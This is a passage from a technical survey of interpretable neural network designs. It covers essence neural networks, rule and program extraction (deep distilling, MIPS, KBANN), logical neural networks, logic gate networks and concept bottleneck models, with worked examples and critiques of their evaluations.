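A neuron's name can also mislead even when its designer knows exactly how the neuron was made. Suppose the stripe in the middle row runs the full width of the 5 by 5 image. The top row then scores −5 and its total is −5 − 4 × (5 − 15) = 35, so the neuron for "top row" fires although the top row is black. Its SVM was trained only to separate a stripe in the top row from vertical stripes, and any full horizontal stripe passes that test. The neuron therefore detects something closer to "wider than tall".

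### Routes and decision trees

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Blazek and Lin used ten cities and had the network choose the next city from 55 numbers: the 45 distances between pairs of cities and ten flags for the salesman's current position. The 90 training maps covered every combination of a current city and a single remaining one. The remaining city was at a distance of 0 from the current one, and the cities already visited were at a distance of 10 from everything. The 5,000 test maps had ten cities scattered at random over a square with sides of 1.

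The pseudocode for this network describes two kinds of differentia neuron. Most compare two moves from the same city, as in "from A, B is closer than C". There are 360 of these, because each of the ten starting cities has 36 pairs of destinations. The other 45, one for each pair of cities, compare a move with its reverse and so register which of the two cities the salesman is in. Every comparison has its own neuron, so a map with more cities needs a much larger network.

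Each subconcept neuron stands for one move and adds up the comparisons that move wins. A move to the nearest city wins all eight of its distance comparisons. It gets another 1 if it starts from the current city, 0 if it ends there and 0.5 otherwise. The right move therefore scores 9. But on a full map every city has a nearest neighbour, so several moves from elsewhere can score 8.5. The network must shift its biases to separate them, a process Blazek and Lin call deliberation.

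The resulting rule is "go to the nearest city you haven't visited", and the ENN's routes matched those of the usual nearest-neighbour algorithm. That algorithm often doesn't find the shortest route. Suppose the salesman starts at 0 on a straight road, with cities at 1, −1.5 and 4. The nearest-neighbour route goes to 1, then −1.5, then 4 and home, a distance of 13. Going to 1, then 4, then −1.5 and home is only 11. Blazek and Lin claim success on "NP-hard problems" in their abstract. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer to such problems, but the ENN only had to find the nearest city at each step, which is easy.

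The decision-tree problem is set up in the same way. A decision tree classifies an input by checking one feature at a time, and the aim is to reproduce a given table of answers with as few checks as possible on average. Each table listed the answers for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features. The 20 training tables needed only one check each, because the answer was always the value of one particular feature or its opposite. The 5,000 test tables came from random trees up to seven checks deep.

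Here the ENN learned to pick the feature that leaves the most lopsided split between yes and no answers. CART, a standard greedy algorithm for building trees, does roughly the same, and the two produced trees of almost exactly the same average depth. The greedy approach has a drawback here too. If the answer is the XOR of two of the ten features, asking about any single feature doesn't make the split more lopsided, so a greedy method has no basis for its first choice.

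Each of the two networks made one decision at a time, and an ordinary program combined the decisions into a route or a tree. After each choice of city, the program updated the distances, moved the flag for the current city and blocked the outputs for cities already visited. For the trees, it divided the table after every question and ran the network again on each part. The gradient-trained networks had the same updating and blocking, but not the deliberation.

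### Whether the comparison was fair

The training sets contain almost nothing except the rule. In the salesman maps, only the current city and the one left vary, so any method that separates those cases with wide margins has already learned much of what it needs to compare distances. Blazek and Lin would say this is intentional, because they describe one purpose of symbolic reasoning as learning simple rules from limited experience and applying them to harder problems, which they call blind generalization. Like a teacher choosing clean examples, they knew the rule when they chose the 90 maps, but data from a hospital or a laboratory won't be selected that way. When Blazek and Lin moved 4,000 of the test maps into the training set, both kinds of network improved only slightly.

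The baselines are also a weakness. They were small, fully connected networks with the same shape as the ENN, a design chosen to suit the ENN. To be fair about size, Blazek and Lin varied the width of each layer up to twice the ENN's. They kept the networks that did best on the test problems themselves, which favours the baselines. None generalized perfectly, but Blazek and Lin did not try a design better suited to the task, such as one that applies the same weights to every row and column.

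Their strongest reply is an experiment that started gradient descent near a working solution. They added random noise to the ENN's weights and trained the resulting network on the same examples. On the orientation problem, training no longer produced a network that handled every diagonal once the noise exceeded 1% of the average weight. For box outlines, the limit was 3%. On the salesman problem, gradient descent did not recover the ENN's performance at any noise level they tried.

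This is good evidence that gradient descent is unlikely to find the rule in this setting, but the setting itself is probably the reason. The orientation network has more than 600,000 weights in its first layer and only 56 training images, so very many weight settings classify every stripe correctly. Once a network reaches one of them, its error is close to zero, and little moves gradient descent towards the settings that also work for diagonals. The noise may explain some of the failure by itself, because the ENN relies on exact ties between rows and columns, and even slight noise turns a tie into an arbitrary yes or no.

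Blazek and Lin believed these were the first cases of blind generalization by artificial neural networks. Whether or not that was true in 2020, gradient-trained networks now do something similar. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on ones of 51 to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, including copying and sorting, at least one of their models generalized to the longer inputs. The researchers picked the best model for each task, much as Blazek and Lin did for their baselines.

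### Turning an ENN into a program

If 784 neurons all make the same comparison at different pixels, two nested loops and one line of code can replace them. Blazek and Lin's pseudocode already did this. Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin automated this replacement in *Deep Distilling* (2021), and a journal version followed in 2024.

According to *Deep distilling*, Blazek's notes published with the code, the program first rescales the weights and sorts the neurons into groups with related patterns of connections, using a long series of checks for known types of pattern. For each group, it picks the kind of loop that best steps through the neurons. It then writes the loops in Python, with the shared pattern of connections as the code inside them. Blazek and colleagues describe the finished code as equivalent to the network but usually orders of magnitude shorter. An engineer who trusts the translation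 can therefore check the code instead of the weights.

The loops also add variables, which the network lacks. An orientation ENN accepts only 28 by 28 images, but the pseudocode has variables for the image's width, row and column, so it describes the procedure for a square of any size. Those variables appear when a person or program notices that hundreds of neurons follow one pattern. No neuron in the ENN represents "any row", so only the distilled code passes the test of binding variables. For one of the problems in the repository, the version that handles any size is in a separate file of "pre-distilled" code, and it's unclear from the notes how much of that generalization was automatic.

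One set of tests used cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change state according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, a cell is on or off and its next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. That gives eight possible patterns and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. UT Southwestern reports that deep distilling used examples from 16 rules to produce a single algorithm that predicted the cells correctly under all 256. A network that had only memorized the 16 rules would have failed on the rest. It helps that every rule is applied the same way, by looking up the current pattern in the rule's table and copying out the answer. The network's input must also include the rule in some form, because otherwise nothing would determine which of the 240 unseen rules to apply.

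Transformers can do part of this. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, trained them on sequences of states from many rules. They predicted the next state with high accuracy even for rules they had not been trained on, but their accuracy fell sharply over several steps. Exact code, by contrast, can be run a thousand times without accumulating error.

In the vision tests, the method again learned from a few perfectly horizontal and vertical lines. According to UT Southwestern, the distilled algorithm then classified zigzags, dotted lines, gradients, shapes made of boxes and images with several lines. The optimization tests included MAX-SAT, where the task is to set each variable to true or false so that as many conditions as possible (such as "A or not B") are satisfied. Blazek and colleagues report that, for problems like this that are too hard to solve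 exactly, the distilled rules resemble existing human-designed algorithms and perform as well or better. Some of the problems were orders of magnitude larger than those in training.

In a 2021 workshop talk, *Distilling generalizable rules from data using Essence Neural Networks*, Lin argued that the method is flexible because it starts from a general-purpose network and doesn't search through a library of logical functions. The translation step, however, depends on a stock of patterns that the program can recognize. The published successes are on problems with a regular structure, where many neurons do the same thing in different places. An ENN that reads handwriting is much less regular, so its code would probably be nearly as long as the list of its weights.

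### Readable code without an ENN

Ordinary gradient-trained networks can also yield short programs. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced a method called MIPS and applied it to recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state (a list of neuron outputs) as they go. If h is the hidden state, x the input and y the output, then at step i

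h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i),

where f and g are small networks.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. Next it collects the hidden states that arise during the task. These often fall into tight clusters or onto a regular grid, so MIPS can replace them with bits or whole numbers. In one dimension, for example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once the states are discrete, f and g are lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces each one.

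For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits a and b. With c and d as the next digits of the two numbers, starting from the right, it produced these updates:

- new a = b XOR c XOR d
- new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise

The output is a, and b is the digit to carry. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the first step has c = d = 1 and gives a = 0 with a carry of 1. The second has c = 1, d = 0 and the carried 1, so it gives the same result. The third has no digits left, so it outputs the carry, and the answer is 100, or 4. Children learn the same method for decimal numbers. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly. The network also meets the requirement for chained steps, because each step uses the carry from the previous one as a premise.

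MIPS found fully correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024, solved 30 of the tasks from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not. These rates depend on the choice of tasks, since Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly. Many of the 32 tasks are also similar, such as summing the last two numbers, the last three, and so on up to seven. MIPS failed when noise blurred the grid of hidden states, and when a network used continuous quantities, as one did to find the most common number in a list.

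Michaud and colleagues also found that networks remembering several whole numbers usually stored each one as a direction in the hidden state. These directions overlapped and did not line up with individual neurons, so few neurons stood for a single number. MIPS could still recover exact symbols and rules from this distributed representation. This is a serious problem for the view that a network needs concept-specific neurons to follow rules, or that people need them to read the rules. Such neurons do make the rules easier to read, and they spare the engineer the step that failed most often.

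Huang and colleagues extended this kind of extraction to ordinary small transformers. They translated the networks into a version of RASP, a programming language whose commands mirror a transformer's operations. The initial translation is exact except for a simplification of one component, but it is very long. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first program had 16,201,616 lines. They then removed every part that made little difference to the output, which left three lines. These count how often each character has occurred and output the one with the highest count.

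On the algorithmic tasks, the researchers could extract short programs from the models that generalized to longer inputs but not from the others. Generalization and extraction matched less closely for formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Models generalized on 14 of these languages, and extraction worked for nine. If the pattern holds up, a short program inside a network may be what allows it to generalize, however its weights were set. But the standard for success was lower than for an ENN, since a program only had to match the network on at least 90% of inputs.

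Another approach trains the network by gradient descent but restricts it so that a program will be easy to extract. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a "Discrete Transformer" that stores each intermediate result as a single number in its own place. Attention units can only copy a number from another position, and small arithmetic units usually take just two numbers each. Training starts with weighted mixtures of possible inputs and gradually turns them into definite choices. A search program then finds a formula for each unit.

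Zhang and colleagues compared their programs with those from MIPS on 24 whole-number tasks. Theirs were perfect on 20 and the MIPS programs on 21. The new method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot represent. For the XOR of the last two bits, p and q, the extracted code simplified to p + q − 2pq, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. Before simplification, the code stored each number separately, but one intermediate number, equal to about 3.57(p − 0.41)(q − 0.41) − 0.61, did not match any concept that people have a name for.

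Language models have recently begun to work on weights directly. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the OpenAI model Astra passed all 478 tasks on networks whose weights a program had written. One of these programs builds a recurrent network out of counters and a small state machine, then shuffles and rescales the units to hide the design. On networks with learned weights, Astra's average pass rate fell from 100% to 84% as the tasks got harder, even when the answer didn't depend on unseen data. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a stricter setting where the model gets the weights as text and cannot run the network. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats such experiments with Anthropic's Claude, again without special training for the task. If general-purpose models can work out small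 networks this well from the weights alone, labelling every neuron in advance matters less than it did in 2020. But the gap between written and learned weights suggests that the way a network gets its weights still affects how easy they are to read.

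## Neurons trained to act as logic gates

An essence neural network gets its meanings from groups of examples, and any rules emerge at the end. Other researchers start from logic, giving each neuron a logical role, such as AND or OR, and training the weights by gradient descent. Plain gradient descent can't train units that output only true or false, so most of these designs allow any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

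### Rules as starting weights

The best-known early design is KBANN, which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed at the University of Wisconsin in the early 1990s. It turns an expert's rules into a network and then trains the network on examples. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* gives each conclusion a unit and each condition of a rule a connection with a weight of 4, or −4 if the condition is negated. The unit's threshold is 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that aren't negated.

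For the rule "A if B, C, D and not E", the threshold is 10. When B, C and D are true and E is false, the weighted sum is 12, so the unit outputs σ(12 − 10) = 0.88. If E is also true, the sum is 8 and the output is 0.12. KBANN also adds connections with weights near zero, so that training can add evidence the expert left out.

Training can turn such a unit into a different gate. If the threshold falls from 10 to 6, the unit for A fires when any three of the four conditions hold.

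Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on promoters, which are short stretches of DNA that start the activity of a gene. They used 53 promoters, 53 other sequences and a set of rules from the biological literature. The rules required exact matches and identified none of the promoters. Even so, starting from these rules, KBANN needed only about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while a standard network needed more than 50 to get that close to its own best. On a second DNA task with sparser rules, the standard network did about two points better than KBANN once it had plenty of data.

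Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, also extracted the revised rules from the network. Their program groups a unit's connections by weight, gives every connection its group's average, and discards groups that never affect the outcome. Suppose a unit has three connections of weight 6.1, four of weight 1.1 and a threshold of 11. One strong input plus all four weak ones gives 10.5, which is below the threshold, but two strong inputs give 12.2. The weak inputs therefore never affect the outcome, and the rule is that any two of the three strong inputs activate the unit.

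For the promoters, this reduced about 3,000 connections to nine rules. On the second DNA task, the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network for 93% of the training examples. When the network was wrong, they matched its answer only 31% of the time, so they are a poor guide to its errors.

Labelling the extracted rules assumes that training doesn't much alter what each unit means. Towell and Shavlik inspected trained networks and found the meanings "usually are quite stable". Their promoter rules only partly support this. The units for two binding regions still detected those regions, though they now accepted imperfect matches. The unit for "conformation", which was supposed to capture the twist of the DNA helix, kept its name, but the network learned to ignore it. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the conformation hypothesis was weaker than biologists thought, which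 is a good use of a readable network. But nothing in ordinary gradient descent makes a unit keep its meaning. Towell and Shavlik described a penalty for departing from the original weights but didn't use it in their main experiments.

### One neuron for each part of a formula

Riegel, Gray and colleagues at IBM later tried to keep each neuron's meaning fixed. Their paper *Logical Neural Networks* (2020) uses one neuron for each simple statement and one for each operation in each formula. The formula "If it is raining and I have no umbrella, I get wet" needs six neurons, three for the statements "raining", "umbrella" and "wet", and three for the operations NOT, AND and IF–THEN. Any other formula that mentions "wet" uses the same "wet" neuron.

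The AND neuron computes

AND = β − Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ), clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

Each xᵢ is the truth value of an input, so 1 − xᵢ is how far that input falls short of full truth. The weight wᵢ sets how much the shortfall matters, and β sets how easily the neuron outputs true. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, weights of 1 and β = 1, the result is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. Doubling the second weight lowers the result to 0.5, and setting that weight to zero removes the second input's effect and gives 0.9. The matching OR neuron computes 1 − β + Σ wᵢxᵢ, again clipped. With weights of 1 and β = 1, inputs of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.5.

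This is a weighted version of Łukasiewicz logic, one of several "fuzzy" logics that allow degrees of truth. Given inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, other fuzzy logics multiply them to get 0.72 or take the smaller one, 0.8. They all agree when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and the ordinary meaning of "and" doesn't settle what should happen in between. In Łukasiewicz logic the shortfalls from 1 add up, so ten conditions that are each 0.9 true make a conjunction with a value of 0. That seems absurd for degrees of truth but makes sense for probabilities, because if ten events each have a probability of 0.9, the chance that all ten happen could be as low as zero, depending on how they are related. Riegel and colleagues describe a variant of their network whose numbers are limits on probabilities in this sense.

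Each neuron outputs two numbers, a lower and an upper bound on its truth value. If nothing is known about a statement, its bounds start at 0 and 1, so the network doesn't treat a missing fact as false. A lower bound that exceeds the upper one indicates a contradiction.

Bounds travel up from statements to formulas, as in an ordinary network, and also back down. With weights of 1 and β = 1, the IF–THEN neuron for "if x then y" computes 1 − x + y, clipped. Take the rule "if it is raining, the street is wet", and suppose that the rule is fully true and "wet" is at most 0.2. Then

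1 − x + y ≥ 1, so x ≤ y ≤ 0.2.

The upper bound on "raining" falls from 1 to 0.2. This is a graded form of the classical inference from "the street isn't wet" to "it isn't raining." If the rule were only known to be at least 0.9 true, the bound would be 0.3.

The new bound can then serve as a premise for any other formula that mentions rain. Upward and downward passes alternate until the bounds stop changing. Each pass can only tighten the bounds, so the process can't return to an earlier state and loop. These networks therefore chain reasoning steps, and anyone can read an intermediate conclusion from its neuron.

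### Keeping the gates while training

Riegel and colleagues restrict the weights to stop neurons from drifting as KBANN's could. An OR neuron must be true if any input is true, and false if all its inputs are false. AND follows from OR and NOT. But because every input must be strong enough to make the OR true by itself, no weight can fall to zero, and training can't discard a useless condition. They address this by reshaping the clipping function as the weights change, so that the neuron still gives a clearly true or false output when its inputs are clearly true or false.

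Training also penalizes contradictions. In one experiment, the network received partial facts about smoking, cancer and friendship among eight people, and eight general rules, which together produced 121 contradictions. Two of the rules accounted for 117 of them. Training removed all 121 by relaxing facts and rules. For example, the rule "friends of smokers smoke" ended with a lower bound of about 0.65. Setting every lower bound to 0 and every upper bound to 1 would also avoid contradictions but would convey no information, so the training score also rewards tight bounds and agreement with the original facts.

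Rules such as "friends of smokers smoke" contain variables, which KBANN could not handle. In a Logical Neural Network, each neuron has a table with one row of bounds for every instance. The neuron for "x is a parent of y" has a row for each pair of people. The rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent involves three people, so its neurons may need a row for every combination of three, or a million rows for 100 people and a billion for 1,000. A rule with k variables and n objects has up to nᵏ instances.

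Each row is logically a separate proposition, as if the network had one neuron per instance. But the rows share the neuron's weights, so a weight learned from one family applies to every other. Riegel and colleagues keep the tables smaller by storing only the combinations that a question seems to need. The network matches "y" in one condition with "y" in another by joining tables, as a database would. This join binds the variables, and the neurons only compute a truth value for each row.

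On a standard test with 102,707 facts about a fictional university, the network answered all 14 queries completely and correctly. One established reasoning program did equally well, while two others found on average 72% and 78% of the answers. The theorem-proving test used only 25 of the 937 common-sense problems that Riegel and colleagues began with, because the network couldn't handle functions or equality. It proved all 25 within seconds.

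Both tests supplied the rules and therefore the predicates, which are basic properties and relations such as "smokes" or "is a friend of". People usually have to choose the predicates. *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (2024) describes how one can write a template for a rule and learn the rule's exact truth table from data, but a person still selects the features in the formula "by hand".

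### Learning rules from tables

In *Neural Reasoning Networks* (2024, presented at AAAI 2025), Carrow, Erwin and colleagues adapted this weighted logic to learn the rules as well. Their networks classify rows of a data table, such as housing records. Layers of AND neurons alternate with layers of OR neurons, and β usually stays at 1. A negative weight means NOT, so the neuron replaces x with 1 − x. The predicates at the bottom are each tied to one column and carry a written description of it. People still supply the columns and their names, but training finds the cut-offs and the combinations.

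Each logic neuron starts training with a few randomly chosen inputs, and gradient descent adjusts their weights. When progress stalls, the program removes predicates with small weights and tries other columns in their place. A bandit algorithm picks the replacements, favouring columns that have proved useful but still trying others. If a new predicate repeats a column already in use, it starts with the opposite sign, which lets the network express a range such as "between 26.5 and 46.5 years old".

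Carrow and colleagues compared the method with ten others on 22 public datasets. They measured AUC, which for two classes is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table gives each method's average AUC relative to a random forest's. A random forest is a standard method that combines many decision trees.

| Method | Relative AUC | Datasets where the Neural Reasoning Network won / lost / tied | Seconds per training trial |
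|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Reasoning Network | 0.980 | – | 114 |
| Neural additive model | 1.028 | 0 / 20 / 2 | 189 |
| Random forest | 1.000 | 5 / 12 / 5 | 37 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.993 | 7 / 9 / 6 | 21 |
| XGBoost (also boosted trees) | 0.979 | 5 / 11 / 6 | 10 |
| Boolean rule learner | 0.913 | 18 / 0 / 4 | 143 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.865 | 12 / 2 / 8 | 174 |

They describe their network as statistically similar to the tree methods and to the neural additive model, but the third column shows that the neural additive model did better on 20 of the 22 datasets and worse on none. That model trains a small separate network for each input column and adds up the outputs. It is also interpretable, although it shows how much each input column contributes and gives no rules. The 43% saving in training time they report is relative to this model and one other interpretable network,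 and XGBoost was more than ten times faster than any of them. The Neural Reasoning Network is much smaller than the other neural networks, with about 1,000 parameters on average, compared with 62,000 for the ordinary network and 861,000 for the additive model.

Its main attraction is that it produces written explanations that are easy to follow. To explain a prediction, a program works down from the output neuron and keeps the conditions that hold for the case and support the answer. It then simplifies them, so that "x > 3 and x > 5" becomes "x > 5". One explanation for an above-median house price in California lists eight conditions. A shortened version, based on the heavier half of the weights, lists four: an average occupancy of at most 2.97, more than 6.06 rooms on average, a latitude of at most 34.475 and a median income above 4.99.

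The explanations averaged 14.8 conditions, compared with 21.3 items for the additive model. These counts aren't quite comparable, since a range with two cut-offs takes more effort to read than a single importance score. To test the explanations' faithfulness, Carrow and colleagues altered one column at a time and measured how much the model's AUC changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the columns' stated importance was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the additive model, 0.73 for the random forest's own scores, and 0.79 for SHAP, a popular external tool for explaining trained models. SHAP did better on a second kind of correlation but took over 20 times as long. Carrow and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help people, and they say it is unclear whether the method would work for images or language.

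*Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) gives translations in both directions between formulas of fuzzy logic and ReLU neurons, the common kind that outputs its weighted sum if positive and 0 otherwise. Many ordinary networks therefore already have a formula for every neuron, so having one is less of an achievement than it sounds. Those formulas are probably long and not about any particular concept, whereas the IBM designs are readable because their inputs have names and their gates are simple. As MIPS showed, a network can also contain rules without every neuron having a meaning. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) defines when a network encodes a set of rules, and requires meanings only for the network's "visible" neurons, usually the inputs and outputs.

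### Learning which gate each neuron is

Differentiable logic gate networks have exact gates and mostly nameless neurons. Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced them in 2022. Each neuron takes just two inputs, a and b, and training decides which of the 16 functions of two true-or-false inputs it should compute. Because this choice is all-or-nothing, the neuron computes a weighted mixture of all 16 during training, as *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) sets out:

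output = Σ pᵢ fᵢ(a, b), where pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / Σ e^(wⱼ).

The fᵢ are smooth versions of the gates, such as ab for AND, a + b − ab for OR and a + b − 2ab for XOR. The pᵢ are positive and add up to 1, and gradient descent adjusts the wᵢ that determine them. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, AND gives 0.72, OR gives 0.98 and XOR gives 0.26, so a neuron that is 70% AND, 20% OR and 10% XOR outputs about 0.73. After training, each neuron keeps only its most heavily weighted gate and the inputs become 0 or 1. The result is an exact logic circuit, which engineers can build directly into a chip.

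Before that last step, a neuron's behaviour may not reveal which gate it is. Half AND and half OR gives

½ab + ½(a + b − ab) = ½a + ½b,

which is also half "copy a" and half "copy b". The two mixtures respond identically to every input, yet they turn into different gates after rounding. Rounding can also change answers. A neuron that is 51% AND and 49% OR outputs 0.49 when only one input is on, and then drops to 0 once it becomes a pure AND.

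In an image classifier with ten classes, the program divides the last layer of gates into ten groups and picks the class whose group has the most gates switched on. With 8,000 gates in that layer, 800 would count toward "7", and no single gate would represent it. The original design also fixes the wiring at random before training begins. A gate in the first layer might compute "this pixel near the top is bright and that one in the corner is dark", which is precise but doesn't match any human concept.

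Much of the recent work is on improving the wiring between gates. *LILogic Net* (2025) learns the connections along with the gates. This can take a lot of computation. If each of 10,000 gates has two inputs, each selected from 10,000 candidates, training has to handle 200 million possible connections. Other work borrows from convolutional networks. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes small trees of gates that slide across an image like filters. A tree of three gates takes four inputs and computes f₃(f₁(a₁, a₂), f₂(a₃, a₄)). *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) extends logic gate networks to sequences, and *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) lists versions for predicting numbers and classifying time series.

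A convolutional version from 2024 remains an important benchmark for images. According to *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), it reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test with ten classes of small colour photographs, using fewer than 29 million gates, far fewer than competing networks needed. Logic gate networks did less well on tabular data, the kind that suits Neural Reasoning Networks. In the comparison by Carrow and colleagues, one had a relative AUC of 0.844, but with only one random seed. With the other seeds its results were no better than chance, so either training is fragile on such data or the baseline should have been set up more carefully.

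The successful image circuit is also impractical to read. Reading its 29 million gates at one per second would take about eleven months, and the reader would learn only what each gate does to its two inputs. Carrow and colleagues call such networks transparent "in some sense" but uninterpretable in practice, which seems right even for smaller circuits with many thousands of gates.

An exact circuit can be useful even if people can't read it. *Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026), which extends the method to gates with three truth values, points out that restricting neurons to logic gates allows formal verification. For example, a program could prove that no change to a single pixel of a given image alters the circuit's answer. However, the engineer has to state the property in terms the circuit contains, so without a gate for "loop" or "stroke",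 the property can refer only to pixels and final answers.

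## Training hidden units to stand for named concepts

Training a logic gate network rewards only correct final answers, so none of its gates has to stand for "loop" or "stroke". If people label the training images with such concepts, training can also reward a hidden unit for matching its label. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) introduced a simple way to apply this old idea to modern networks. One layer is resized to have one unit per labelled concept, and the rest of the network computes its answer from those units alone.

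### Three ways to train a bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into a list of predicted concepts. The second, f, turns that list into an answer, so the output is f(g(x)). Each training example needs a correct answer y and correct values for the concepts c₁ to cₖ. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the parts:

- Independent training fits g to predict the concepts and separately fits f to predict the answer from the true concepts. In use, f has to work from g's predictions, which it never met in training.
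- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both parts at once.

For each example, the joint method adds up two kinds of error:

L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here L measures how wrong a prediction is. For a yes-or-no concept, it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct value. λ sets how much errors on the concepts count relative to errors on the answer, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary network.

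Koh and colleagues tried the method on two datasets. One has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colours and beak shapes. The other has 36,369 knee x-rays, with an arthritis grade from 0 to 3 and ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. The knee column gives the root-mean-square error in the grade.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Error in knee grade |
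|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The ordinary network has no concept units, so its 9.3% comes from fitting a weighted sum of its hidden units to each concept after training. Training with concept labels therefore made the concepts considerably easier to read. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees, where the sequential model did as well as the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On birds, it lowered accuracy by at least two percentage points. Joint training lost the least accuracy on birds because it could adjust the concepts to suit the answer, but this adjustment later turned out to be a problem.

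### Correcting one concept

A person can overrule a concept unit and let f recompute the answer, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. Suppose a model has to choose between crow and raven, two black birds that differ in size, and f computes

score for raven − score for crow = 6 × large − 3.

For a photograph of a distant raven, the units for black wings and black beak correctly output 0.97 and 0.95, but the unit for "large" outputs 0.2. The raven score minus the crow score is −1.8, so the probability of a raven is σ(−1.8) = 0.14 and the model answers "crow". A birdwatcher sees from a fence post in the photograph that the bird is large and changes that unit's output to 1. This raises the difference to 3 and the probability to 0.95, so the model answers "raven". The birdwatcher only had to judge the bird's size, which is easier than naming the species.

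Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models trained independently or sequentially also improved, but large gains took several corrections. These results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge for the birds, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake. The bird labels also leave out variation within a species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, the researchers labelled every crow as having them.

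Correcting the predicted concepts helped independently trained models most and didn't help the joint bird model. A knee model trained jointly with λ = 0.01 did slightly worse when it received the true concepts. This suggests that its units carried information beyond their labeled concepts, because true values should not otherwise have hurt.

### How a labelled unit leaks

A unit labelled "black wings" can carry other information in its exact value. Suppose the list of concepts leaves out size, so that nothing on it separates crows from ravens. The unit could output 0.99 for crows and 0.95 for ravens. Both values mean "yes", but f can compute the probability of a raven as

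σ(100 × (0.97 − black wings)),

which is 0.88 for ravens and 0.12 for crows. Joint training encourages this. Lowering the unit's output on a raven from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the concept error by 0.04, or 0.0004 after multiplying by λ = 0.01. Meanwhile the error on the answer falls from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.13.

Suppose a birdwatcher sees that a raven's wings are certainly black and sets the unit to 1. The formula gives σ(−3) = 0.05, so the model outputs "crow". The birdwatcher was right about the wings, but the correction erased the information that f was using. Researchers call this problem concept leakage.

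In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) showed that a concept unit can carry information beyond its named concept. They trained models to grade knee x-rays using only one concept unit each. For one of the ten concepts, a model given the concept's true value had an error of 0.80 in predicting the grade. The jointly trained model, which had to predict that concept from the x-ray, had an error of only 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten units. The single unit must therefore have carried much of the information about the grade itself. Independently trained models showed no such advantage, and sequentially trained models showed only a small one.

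Leakage can occur even under sequential training, where the concepts cannot adapt to the answer, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and trained two units to detect those digits, so the correct output was always "no". They froze the units and trained a second network to decide from the two outputs whether a digit was odd or even. The second network reached 69% accuracy, whereas the true concept labels would have given 50% because they never vary.

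The units leak information through their graded outputs. The unit for "is 4", for example, may respond slightly more to a 9 than to a 0, because a 9 looks more like a 4. Mahinpei and colleagues found that this unit's output tracked the direction along which the digits vary most, with a correlation of −0.72, and that this direction alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time. Units for meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, leaked in the same way. The graded differentia neurons in an essence neural network would presumably leak too.

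### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy for leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared these "hard" bottlenecks with the usual "soft" ones on the bird photographs. Their measure of concept accuracy counts an image only if all 112 concepts are right, so a model that was 97% accurate on each concept, with independent errors, would score about 3%. The training times are their figures for each pass through the data multiplied by the number of passes.

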